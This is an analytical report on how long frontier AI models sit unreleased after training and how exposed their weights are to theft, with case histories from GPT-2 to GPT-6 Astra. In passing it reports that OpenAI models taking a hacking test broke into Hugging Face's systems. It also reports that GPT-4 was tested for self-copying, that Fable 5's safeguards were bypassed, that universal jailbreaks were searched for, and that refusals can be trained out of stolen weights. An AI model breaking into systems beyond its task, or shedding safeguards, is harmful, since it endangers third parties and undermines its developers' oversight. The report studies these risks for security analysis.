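# Frontier AI models between training and public release: how long they wait and how exposed their weights are to theft

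## From the end of training to public release

OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and launched the model in March 2023. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. During the seven months between those dates, outsiders could use GPT-4 only by invitation, and anyone who stole it would have had a model that no customer could buy.

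Developers usually wait before releasing a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and chips, notes that there is often a delay of "weeks or months" between the end of training and the public announcement. Developers spend part of this time on safety testing, and some outsiders want them to test for longer. But a longer wait also leaves more time for someone to steal the model from the developer's servers, and it may be the most capable model in existence. Whether longer testing adds much to the danger depends on how long the waits are, how likely a theft is in any given month, and how much a thief would gain by getting the model early.

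### What a thief would take

A thief would target the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given suitable hardware and software.

RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights in particular, rather than a developer's other secrets, because they are the end result of all the spending on data, computing power and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network before training starts. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of text. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and a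 thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway. These are 2024 prices, but training a model costs so much more than running one that newer figures would hardly change the comparison.

The thief can then do more than a paying customer can. A customer's requests pass through the developer's servers, where filters may block them and staff may spot a pattern and close the account. A stolen copy runs without those controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves. One is the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, which somebody who holds the weights can train away. The same research agenda warns that a foreign adversary could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by theft. A loss of years seems to be the upper limit, because a copy of one model does not include the data, code or staff that would produce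 the next one, and it goes out of date as fast as the original.

News coverage uses "leak" for several different events, including two that are far less serious than theft. Both happened with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos within a month of each other in spring 2026.

In the first, outsiders learned about the model but could not run it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The draft gave the model's name and showed that Anthropic thought it was far ahead of any other at hacking. This kind of leak still does some harm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges in a footnote to its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that secrecy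 about a model gives it some protection, presumably because people rarely look for something they have not heard of.

The second was unauthorised access to the running model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to a limited number of companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was from details of the company's past practices that other hackers had obtained. The group could send the model requests and read the answers, but there is no report that it ever had the weights, so "leaked" is the wrong word. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access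 to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random forum had got in, China already had too, but this was a guess, and it concerned access to the model rather than theft of its weights.

If intruders only have access to a model, the developer can cut them off by closing the account, moving the model or switching it off, and they keep only the answers they have collected. The developer can't do this once they have stolen the weights. According to METR, withdrawing a model from the public or from staff stops the harm that comes from using it, but the weights remain a target for as long as the developer keeps them.

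### The stages of the wait

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns over weeks or months to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. OpenAI left the base version of GPT-4 out of its risk analysis because the outside experts it recruited to attack the model struggled to get anything useful from it. A stolen base model is therefore worth most to a rival developer that can finish training it, and much less to a criminal gang.

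In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and rewards it for desirable outputs. This shapes the model's behaviour and, increasingly, its skill at reasoning and programming. Post-training can end weeks after pretraining. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, and Altman told staff to expect the "very strong" model in "a few weeks".

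Throughout training, the developer saves snapshots of the model, each of which is worth stealing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also describes a "helpful only" version that the company used for some of its risk tests. This version was trained without any safeguards, so a thief would not need to remove them.

Developers can start using a model internally well before its training ends. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Such early use puts the model within reach of more people and machines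 while the developer is still changing it.

Outside testing often overlaps with training too. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4, and it eventually recruited more than 50. They tested early versions first, then later ones with safeguards still under development, and OpenAI used their findings to change the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control.

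Some models then go through a restricted release, in which only selected organisations get access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, offering it to about 40 companies for defensive security work. The last stage is general release, when any customer can start using the model, usually without receiving its weights.

### Where the count starts

The exposure window is the time from the end of training to general release. The release date is easy to find, but the date training ended is harder to determine because "finished training" can refer to the end of either phase.

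A developer's stated date for the end of training may mark only the end of pretraining. OpenAI said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but in the same document it described a later version, GPT-4-launch, which it had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful and was still testing on 10 March 2023, days before the launch. August was most likely the end of pretraining. It was similarly unclear in March 2026 whether Mythos had finished training. Nolan reported that Anthropic had written in its draft that training was complete, while a spokesperson told Fortune that "we're developing" the model. Both statements can be true if post-training continued.

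An invented model makes the differences easy to compute. Suppose its developer keeps to this schedule in a year without a leap day:

| Date | Event | Days until general release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Pretraining ends | 122 |
| 14 February | Staff start using an early snapshot | 87 |
| 3 March | Outside testers receive a snapshot | 70 |
| 20 March | Post-training ends with the final snapshot | 53 |
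| 2 April | Restricted release | 40 |
| 12 May | General release | 0 |

The wait can reasonably be counted as either 122 or 53 days. A journalist who knew only about the restricted release would report 40. If one developer's wait were counted the first way and another's the second, comparing 122 days with 53 would not show which developer was slower.

Counting from the final snapshot can also hide delays caused by safety testing. Suppose the outside testers report a serious flaw in mid-March, and the developer spends three extra weeks on post-training to fix it. The final snapshot now dates from 10 April, and general release moves to 2 June. The window grows from 122 days to 143 if counted from the end of pretraining, but stays at 53 if counted from the final snapshot, even though a very capable model has remained unreleased on the servers for three more weeks.

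The longer count is usually the better guide to theft risk, because a capable thief would also take the base model or an unfinished snapshot. The shorter count applies when the thief needs a finished product. More testing does not have to lengthen either count. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. Tests run alongside training lengthen the wait only if they reveal something that needs fixing. METR argues that testing shortly before release does little about theft, because the weights have already existed for some time by then, but it still considers such tests probably necessary for other reasons.

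### What general release changes

The weights stay secret after general release, but they are probably on more machines than before because a commercial model has to serve customers around the clock. RAND notes that this need for constant online availability limits how far a developer can isolate a model. So the chance of theft in a given month may well be higher after launch than before it.

Public release makes stolen weights less valuable, because anyone can then buy access to most of what the model can do. Rivals can also study the model's answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation that transfers some of the model's abilities without a break-in. Weights stolen a week after launch are still useful, because the thief can run the model without being monitored, retrain it at will and stop paying the developer.

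General release does not end the wait for capabilities that the developer holds back. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June 2026, but according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passes certain requests about cyberattack, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief with the weights would have the abilities that Anthropic considered most dangerous, which ordinary customers could not buy.

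A restricted release changes less. A few dozen organisations can use the model while their competitors cannot, and the number of people with access rises sharply. Lindner estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos across about 40 companies. A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which ends the problem of theft. RAND excludes such models from its study because guarding a particular copy is then pointless.

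Some models never reach general release, so their window has no end date. Anthropic decided against general release for Mythos Preview, largely because of its hacking skills. One could treat its window as ending when the public could first buy a model about as good. Axios described Fable 5 as "Mythos-level", which would put that date at 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview's restricted release began. This convention is reasonable for most purposes but works badly for hacking, because Fable 5 routes the riskier requests to Opus 4.8. A shelved model is no safer from theft than one awaiting launch, unless the developer deletes it or guards it better.

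### What outsiders can find out

Almost everything known about this period comes from the developers. Charnock and colleagues describe a persistent lack of visibility into models in internal use. They also point out that these models can keep changing through further training, so there is no natural time to report on them. Outsiders can do little to check what a company chooses to disclose without access to the models.

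Published dates are still the best source for the length of the wait, provided the developer says which event it is counting from. Outside testers' records can also give a minimum. If a government institute had a working snapshot on 3 March, the model existed by then, whatever the developer later says about when training finished, and the wait lasted at least from that date until release. These records can miss the weeks before the testers got access.

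Estimating what a thief would gain requires measuring how far an unreleased model is ahead of those anyone can already buy, as well as how long it waits for release. A model stolen two months before release is worth little if it is only slightly better than its public rivals. Security incidents and assessments help show how likely a theft is. A discovered break-in proves that a defence failed, but a year without one is weaker evidence, because a break-in may have gone unnoticed.

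Researchers can estimate how much risk an extra month of testing adds by combining the length of the window between training and release with a theft rate, which is the chance per month that somebody steals the weights given that nobody has yet. Nobody has measured that rate for frontier developers. The calculation can show which assumptions the answer depends on, but choosing among them is partly a matter of judgment for forecasters and security specialists. Their opinions are most useful when they give a number and explain their reasoning.

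## Developers' published dates, 2019 to 2025

Developers rarely said when they finished training models released before 2026. The few indications they gave suggest waits of about two months to about a year before release. GPT-4's wait is the best documented, although OpenAI gave more than one figure for how long it worked on the model before launch.

### GPT-4's timeline

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the date of a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2023) that quotes the launch announcement. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access, while software developers had to join a waiting list. Training had finished sometime in August 2022, so the wait was 195 to 225 days.

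In its launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning" the model. The first version of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), dated 15 March, gave "eight months" of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. OpenAI later changed this to "six months" and noted in a footnote that some safety work, such as tests of earlier snapshots, had started before then. Elsewhere in the report, it dated its launch preparations from "early August", a little over seven months before the release.

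The eight-month and six-month figures are compatible if they measure different things. Counting every calendar month from August to March gives eight. Six months before launch is mid-September, a few weeks after pretraining probably ended, and OpenAI may have begun its main alignment work around then. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not explain why it changed the number. The exposure window runs from August in either case. OpenAI said at launch that it had also been using GPT-4 for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but it did not say since when.

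### Whether safety testing caused the delay

People sometimes cite GPT-4 as a finished model that OpenAI held back for six or eight months to test its safety. Others think OpenAI was still finishing the model while testing it. If the first account is right, safety testing added half a year to the time in which someone could steal the unreleased model, but if the second is right, it may have added very little.

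OpenAI's explanation supports the first account. The company wrote that "one of the reasons" it spent so long on safety work before launch was its worry about setting off a race in which developers cut corners on safety. Most of GPT-4's knowledge was also probably already there in August, because in OpenAI's tests the base model did as well on average as the post-trained model on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Users could easily talk that first version into breaking its rules, and a roughly finished GPT-4 might have been no worse at following them.

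There is also good evidence that GPT-4 was unfinished. OpenAI wrote that it had aligned the model using lessons from ChatGPT, which had no public users until 30 November. The launch version therefore can't have been complete in August, and probably was not complete before December. OpenAI also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI said the version it later launched could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so the company was still improving the model's abilities as well as its behaviour.

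A tester's account also suggests that the safety training took a long time to work. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz recalls that late in testing, OpenAI supplied a "-safety" version and told testers to expect it to refuse unsafe requests. He says it still did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

The two causes are hard to separate because the same training served both purposes. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for giving helpful answers and for refusing dangerous requests. Human raters preferred its answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts, and it responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. OpenAI would have needed much of this work to sell the model even if it had not cared about catastrophic risks. Testing did create some extra work. For example, after outside experts reported problems, OpenAI collected more data to teach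 GPT-4 to refuse questions about making dangerous chemicals. But these experts each spent only 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023), so their sessions could easily have run alongside other work.

The second account seems closer to the truth, at least for most of the wait. OpenAI has never said when it had a version it would have sold if safety had not been a concern, so outsiders can't work out how much time safety added. The wording of its documents doesn't settle the matter either, because if OpenAI had launched after twelve months, it could truthfully have described twelve months of testing and improvement.

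OpenAI considered waiting longer. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the launch would affect the race between developers. They predicted that delaying another six months would slow the race, and so would a quieter announcement. The delay would have moved the launch to September 2023 and made the wait between training and release a little over a year. OpenAI explained why quiet announcements might not help much but gave no reason for rejecting the delay. In that discussion, it weighed competition and safety standards but did not mention that someone might steal the model before launch.

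### GPT-4 in Bing

Some of the public used GPT-4 before its launch without knowing it. On 14 March, the day of the launch, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine, which included a chatbot, had been running on GPT-4. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that people who had tried the Bing preview in the last five weeks had used "an early version of this powerful model", as GeekWire and Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft had unveiled the preview on 7 February, five weeks before the launch.

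If the window ended on that date, it would be 160 to 190 days long. For most purposes 14 March is the better end date, because the preview had a waiting list, its users did not know which model they were talking to, and OpenAI was still improving GPT-4. But people who got into the preview could already do some of what a thief could have done with the weights, so stealing the model was becoming less useful before the official launch.

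In the dispute about the delay, the preview is weak evidence that GPT-4 was ready in February. Microsoft judged an early version good enough for the public five weeks before OpenAI launched its own, but that version argued with users and, as Fortune recalled, tried to persuade people to leave their spouses.

Microsoft may have tested GPT-4 on the public even earlier, in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing there that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. According to the NZ Herald, he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the safety board that was supposed to review such tests. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

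Microsoft's earlier account seems to support Shaw. Al-Sibai reports in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* that the company described the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, as a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing more than a year before. When the tests began, GPT-4 was still months from finishing training, so they can't have started with the finished model. Microsoft could still have switched to GPT-4 later in the year.

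Later reporting mostly supports Kokotajlo. Windows Central relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India. The New Yorker reached the same conclusion in April 2026 after more than 100 interviews and a review of internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. So GPT-4 probably reached some Indian users in 2022. The test does not end the exposure window, because those users could not have chosen to use GPT-4. But the model was probably running in a live service at a second company months before launch, which would have given attackers another place to look for it.

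### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI had held back a model before GPT-4, that time openly. On 14 February 2019, it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading or abusive text on a large scale. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The exposure window was longer, because OpenAI must have finished training before the announcement, but it did not say when.

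In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two computer science graduates published their own replication of the full model. From then until OpenAI released the original weights, a thief would have gained little by stealing them, because anyone could download a similar model.

Anthropic probably waited longer with its first Claude model than OpenAI did with GPT-4. On 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, according to Willison (2026). If "spring" means March to May, the wait was between nine and a half and twelve and a half months. Some chronologies put the end of training in August 2022, which would make the wait about as long as GPT-4's.

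The model Anthropic released was probably not the one it had trained in spring 2022, since the company had most of a year to improve it. The figure therefore measures how long Anthropic had some version of Claude before the public did. A thief in summer 2022 would have stolen an older model, but it may still have been better than anything then on sale. Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed.

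Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the clearest early case of a developer waiting by choice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained that the company had not wanted to start an arms race, and that "probably the world gained a few months" from its decision. He thought the decision had probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market, NDTV reported. Wanting to avoid starting a race can explain the wait only until ChatGPT's launch, when in Amodei's view the race had begun. Anthropic took another 104 days to launch Claude, which must have some other explanation, such as the ordinary work of preparing a product.

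### The cases from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders write that OpenAI had kept the model secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed.

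The project was ten months old, but o1's weights may have been much younger. OpenAI probably trained several models with the new method before it had one ready to release. A thief who broke in that November might have taken an early prototype, and the training method might have been worth more than the weights. The ten months are good evidence that a company can keep an important advance from the public for most of a year, but they don't reliably show how long a nearly finished o1 was stored on OpenAI's servers.

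In a late January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei wrote of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which is between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one on 20 June 2024 and an upgrade on 22 October, and Amodei did not specify which he meant. The wait was about two to five months if he meant the first, or about six to nine if he meant the upgrade.

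Two months seems the most likely of these for the June model. Anthropic listed April 2024 as the cut-off for its training data, so pretraining almost certainly did not end in January. Amodei also had a reason to emphasise the model's age, because an earlier training date for Sonnet strengthened his argument that DeepSeek had only recently approached the performance of an older American model. It is unclear whether he was including post-training, which would probably have run closer to the release.

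In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. This was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. GPT-5, which it launched in August, was a separate model. A company can thus release a new flagship model while keeping back another that is stronger in at least one subject. OpenAI didn't say when it had finished training the experimental model, so its announcement shows only that it planned to wait several months.

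| Model | Start event | Release date | Length | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | At least 8½ months | OpenAI's announcements | High for both dates; end of training unknown |
| First Claude | Training, spring 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 9½ to 12½ months | Anthropic; Willison | Medium: the released version was probably newer |
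| GPT-4 | Probable end of pretraining, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months | OpenAI; Willison | High |
| GPT-4, early version in Bing | Probable end of pretraining, August 2022 | 7 February 2023, preview only | 5 to 6 months | GeekWire; Fortune | High, but not a general release |
| o1 | Q* already in existence, November 2023 | September 2024, preview version | 10 months | Buck and Anders | Low: dates a project, not the weights |
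| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training, January to April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei's essay | Medium: 2 months most likely |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgrade | Training, January to April 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 6 to 9 months | Amodei's essay | Low: he may have meant the first version |
| Olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | None given | Several months planned | OpenAI's announcement | Low: a plan, with no training date |

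### Whether the waits became shorter

Buck and Anders think AI companies now tend to release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluations, mainly because competition has increased. OpenAI's lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, and they argue that the company "probably can't afford to sit on a leading model for seven months". They wrote this after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which they treat as a partial exception because Anthropic published the model's test results about a month after staff started using it.

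The argument is plausible, because a company loses customers every week it waits when a competitor is about to release something just as good. There is some evidence of this pressure at OpenAI in spring 2024. Members of its safety team felt pushed to hurry through tests of GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, to meet a May launch date, according to three anonymous sources in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The launch date seems to have determined how much time there was for testing.

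But neither source gives the length of a wait. OpenAI could have hurried the tests of GPT-4o many months after it finished pretraining the model. Buck and Anders start counting only when both training and evaluations are finished, so a company that tested a model for three months and released it the day after testing ended would count as releasing it quickly. They also estimate that working inside an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which is close to the median view of the company staff they asked. That estimate covers everything an employee might learn, including safety methods and company politics, so it doesn't mean that models wait 2.5 months for release.

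The dates in the table only loosely fit the idea that waits have become shorter. The two models from 2022 waited between six and a half and twelve and a half months, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have waited just two. But if Amodei meant the October upgrade, the wait could have been as long as GPT-4's. The other two recent cases, o1 and the olympiad model, also suggest long waits. Both began as research projects that OpenAI had to turn into products, so competition may have shortened the wait for ordinary new models but had little effect on the wait for experimental ones.

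The larger problem is that developers choose which dates to publish. OpenAI described its months of work on GPT-4 as evidence of caution, Anthropic presented its handling of Claude as restraint, and Amodei mentioned Sonnet's age to make a point about DeepSeek. A company gains less from announcing a release three weeks after training, and it may prefer not to admit that it kept a model for a year. The published cases are therefore not a fair sample of waits, and the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

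Publishing only some dates could create a false trend. Suppose a developer trains four models in 2022 and releases them after one, one, two and eight months. It publishes only the eight-month wait, to show how careful it was. In 2024 it trains four more models with the same waits but publishes only the two-month one. Outsiders would see the wait fall from eight months to two, although the average was three months in both years. The real record is about as sparse, and it also measures waits from different starting events.

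A list of models released by the end of 2025 is also biased because it leaves out models that finished training that year but had not yet been released. Any model on the list that finished training late in the year must have had a short wait, so waits will tend to look shorter for the most recent models even if nothing has changed. Correcting for this would require a list of the models that developers had trained but not released, and no developer published one.

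## Developers' published dates in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed powerful models in 2026, and the dates they published show roughly how long the delays lasted. Both companies said the main reason was their models' hacking skills, which they did not want to offer to the public before building safeguards. Safety testing seems to have added less time than building the safeguards, partly because the companies ran some of the tests during training.

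### Claude Mythos Preview

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw early signs that the model would be unusually capable. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. The model passed, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026. It announced the model and began the restricted release 42 days later, on 7 April.

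The exposure window opened before 24 February. Anthropic needed a working snapshot of the model for the review, so it had one by 23 February at the latest and had almost certainly finished pretraining by then. A few researchers may already have been using the model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the review came before "broader" use of the model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself.

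The review could have delayed the model by at most about a day. Anthropic also kept its slowest tests from delaying the release. In some of these, experts try to plan a biological attack with the model's help. These trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot without safeguards, then used automated tests to check that it was about as capable as the final model. This saves time, but automated tests may miss skills that a model picks up late in training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model.

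Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the hacking skills it showed in tests. The model found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers, and worked out without human help how to exploit them. In later testing, according to Axios, it took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic feared that general release would speed up attacks, so it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software and let them look for flaws first.

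No rule required Anthropic to delay the release. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. It also thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the delay from the policy.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model other than GPT-2 that the public could not use at all at first. That overlooks the first Claude, which Anthropic kept to itself in 2022, and the olympiad model that OpenAI announced in 2025. Mythos Preview does stand out in another way: Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale.

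### Fable 5 and the 105 days

Ordinary customers could first use a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available. That was 105 days after staff got Mythos Preview and 63 days after its restricted release began.

The 105 days measure how long Anthropic's staff could use a model of this class before the public could. They are not the exposure window of Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a different model. Mythos Preview's window has no end date. Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

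Fable 5 probably had a shorter wait. On 7 April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date, so it had probably not yet finished Mythos 5, which is better. If so, fewer than 63 days passed between the final snapshot and general release. Some working version must have existed for several weeks before that, though. Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use during the pre-release period", and says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

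Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn, who said the timing of Fable 5's release was "very much due to us feeling more confident" about the safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering. In its launch post, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards "over the past few months". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the last month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

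Anthropic seems to have wanted Fable 5 on sale quickly, which counts against the more cynical explanation that it enjoyed being the only company with full use of its best model. It let the classifiers block many harmless requests rather than spend longer making them precise, and wrote that it chose these priorities "in order to launch Fable more quickly". It also had financial reasons to launch. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8, and Nolan noted that just over a week before the launch it had filed to sell shares to the public.

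Anthropic might have launched sooner if it had started work on the classifiers earlier. Classifiers are separate from the main model's weights, so a developer can work on them while the model is still training. Anthropic doubled the team only in the final month, but it had less reason to move people from other work until it tested Mythos Preview and learned how good it was at hacking. Testing for dangerous skills earlier could therefore shorten a wait like this one, because the developer would learn sooner which safeguards it needs.

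On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because many weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it off.

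The exposure window in effect reopened for those 19 days, because the weights still existed but customers could not use the model. The public has had steady access to a model of this class only since 1 July, 127 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. Pre-release testing did not cause the last part of that wait.

### GPT-5.6 and the US government

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began the restricted release the next day. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. General release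 followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The request therefore delayed general release by at most 13 days, and possibly less, because OpenAI had its own reasons to go slowly. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing the model in phases partly because its tests could not cover every way people might misuse it. It planned to keep testing during the restricted release. But it objected to the arrangement, saying that this kind of government access should not become the "long-term default".

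OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards before the restricted release. If that means at least two weeks, OpenAI had a version good enough to test about four weeks before general release.

OpenAI called this its most intensive safeguard testing yet. It included the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. With 10,000 such chips, that work would take about 70 hours. A developer with enough chips can therefore make automated testing much more intensive without adding much to the wait, though extra chips don't speed up human testers in the same way.

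Government reviews could become a regular part of the wait. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a framework for voluntary reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that developers could give the government access to powerful new models under this framework for up to 30 days before wider release. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. A 30-day review would delay release by the full 30 days only if it started when the developer was otherwise ready to launch.

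### GPT-6 Astra

Of OpenAI's delays in 2026 with published dates, the longest came in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes tests the company had run over the previous few days on an upcoming model called Astra. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI had concluded from these tests that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, at "High".

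OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That was 27 days after the August announcement, but the full wait between training and release was longer, because Astra already worked well enough to test in early August. Some customers had to wait past 3 September because OpenAI limited the first phase to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

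OpenAI's staff had Astra "weeks before launch", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as programming agents. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview served a similar purpose. These checks keep a new model from most staff in its first days, but they do not necessarily delay general release.

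Two days before launching Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after other OpenAI models, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A thief could have taken the earlier snapshots at any time during the two-week pause, but measuring the wait from the final snapshot leaves that pause out.

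OpenAI used part of the delay to protect the weights. It added encryption, monitoring and limits on network access, and stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. The delay may therefore have lowered the monthly theft rate, even though it lengthened the time the weights were at risk. Anthropic's work on classifiers for Fable 5 had no such benefit, because classifiers don't stop anyone from copying the weights.

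The delay also helped OpenAI commercially. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a 5 September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's programming tool Codex. He called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had made staff so productive that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months. Liberty argues that such a lead could grow if each unreleased model helps its developer build the next one before rivals catch up.

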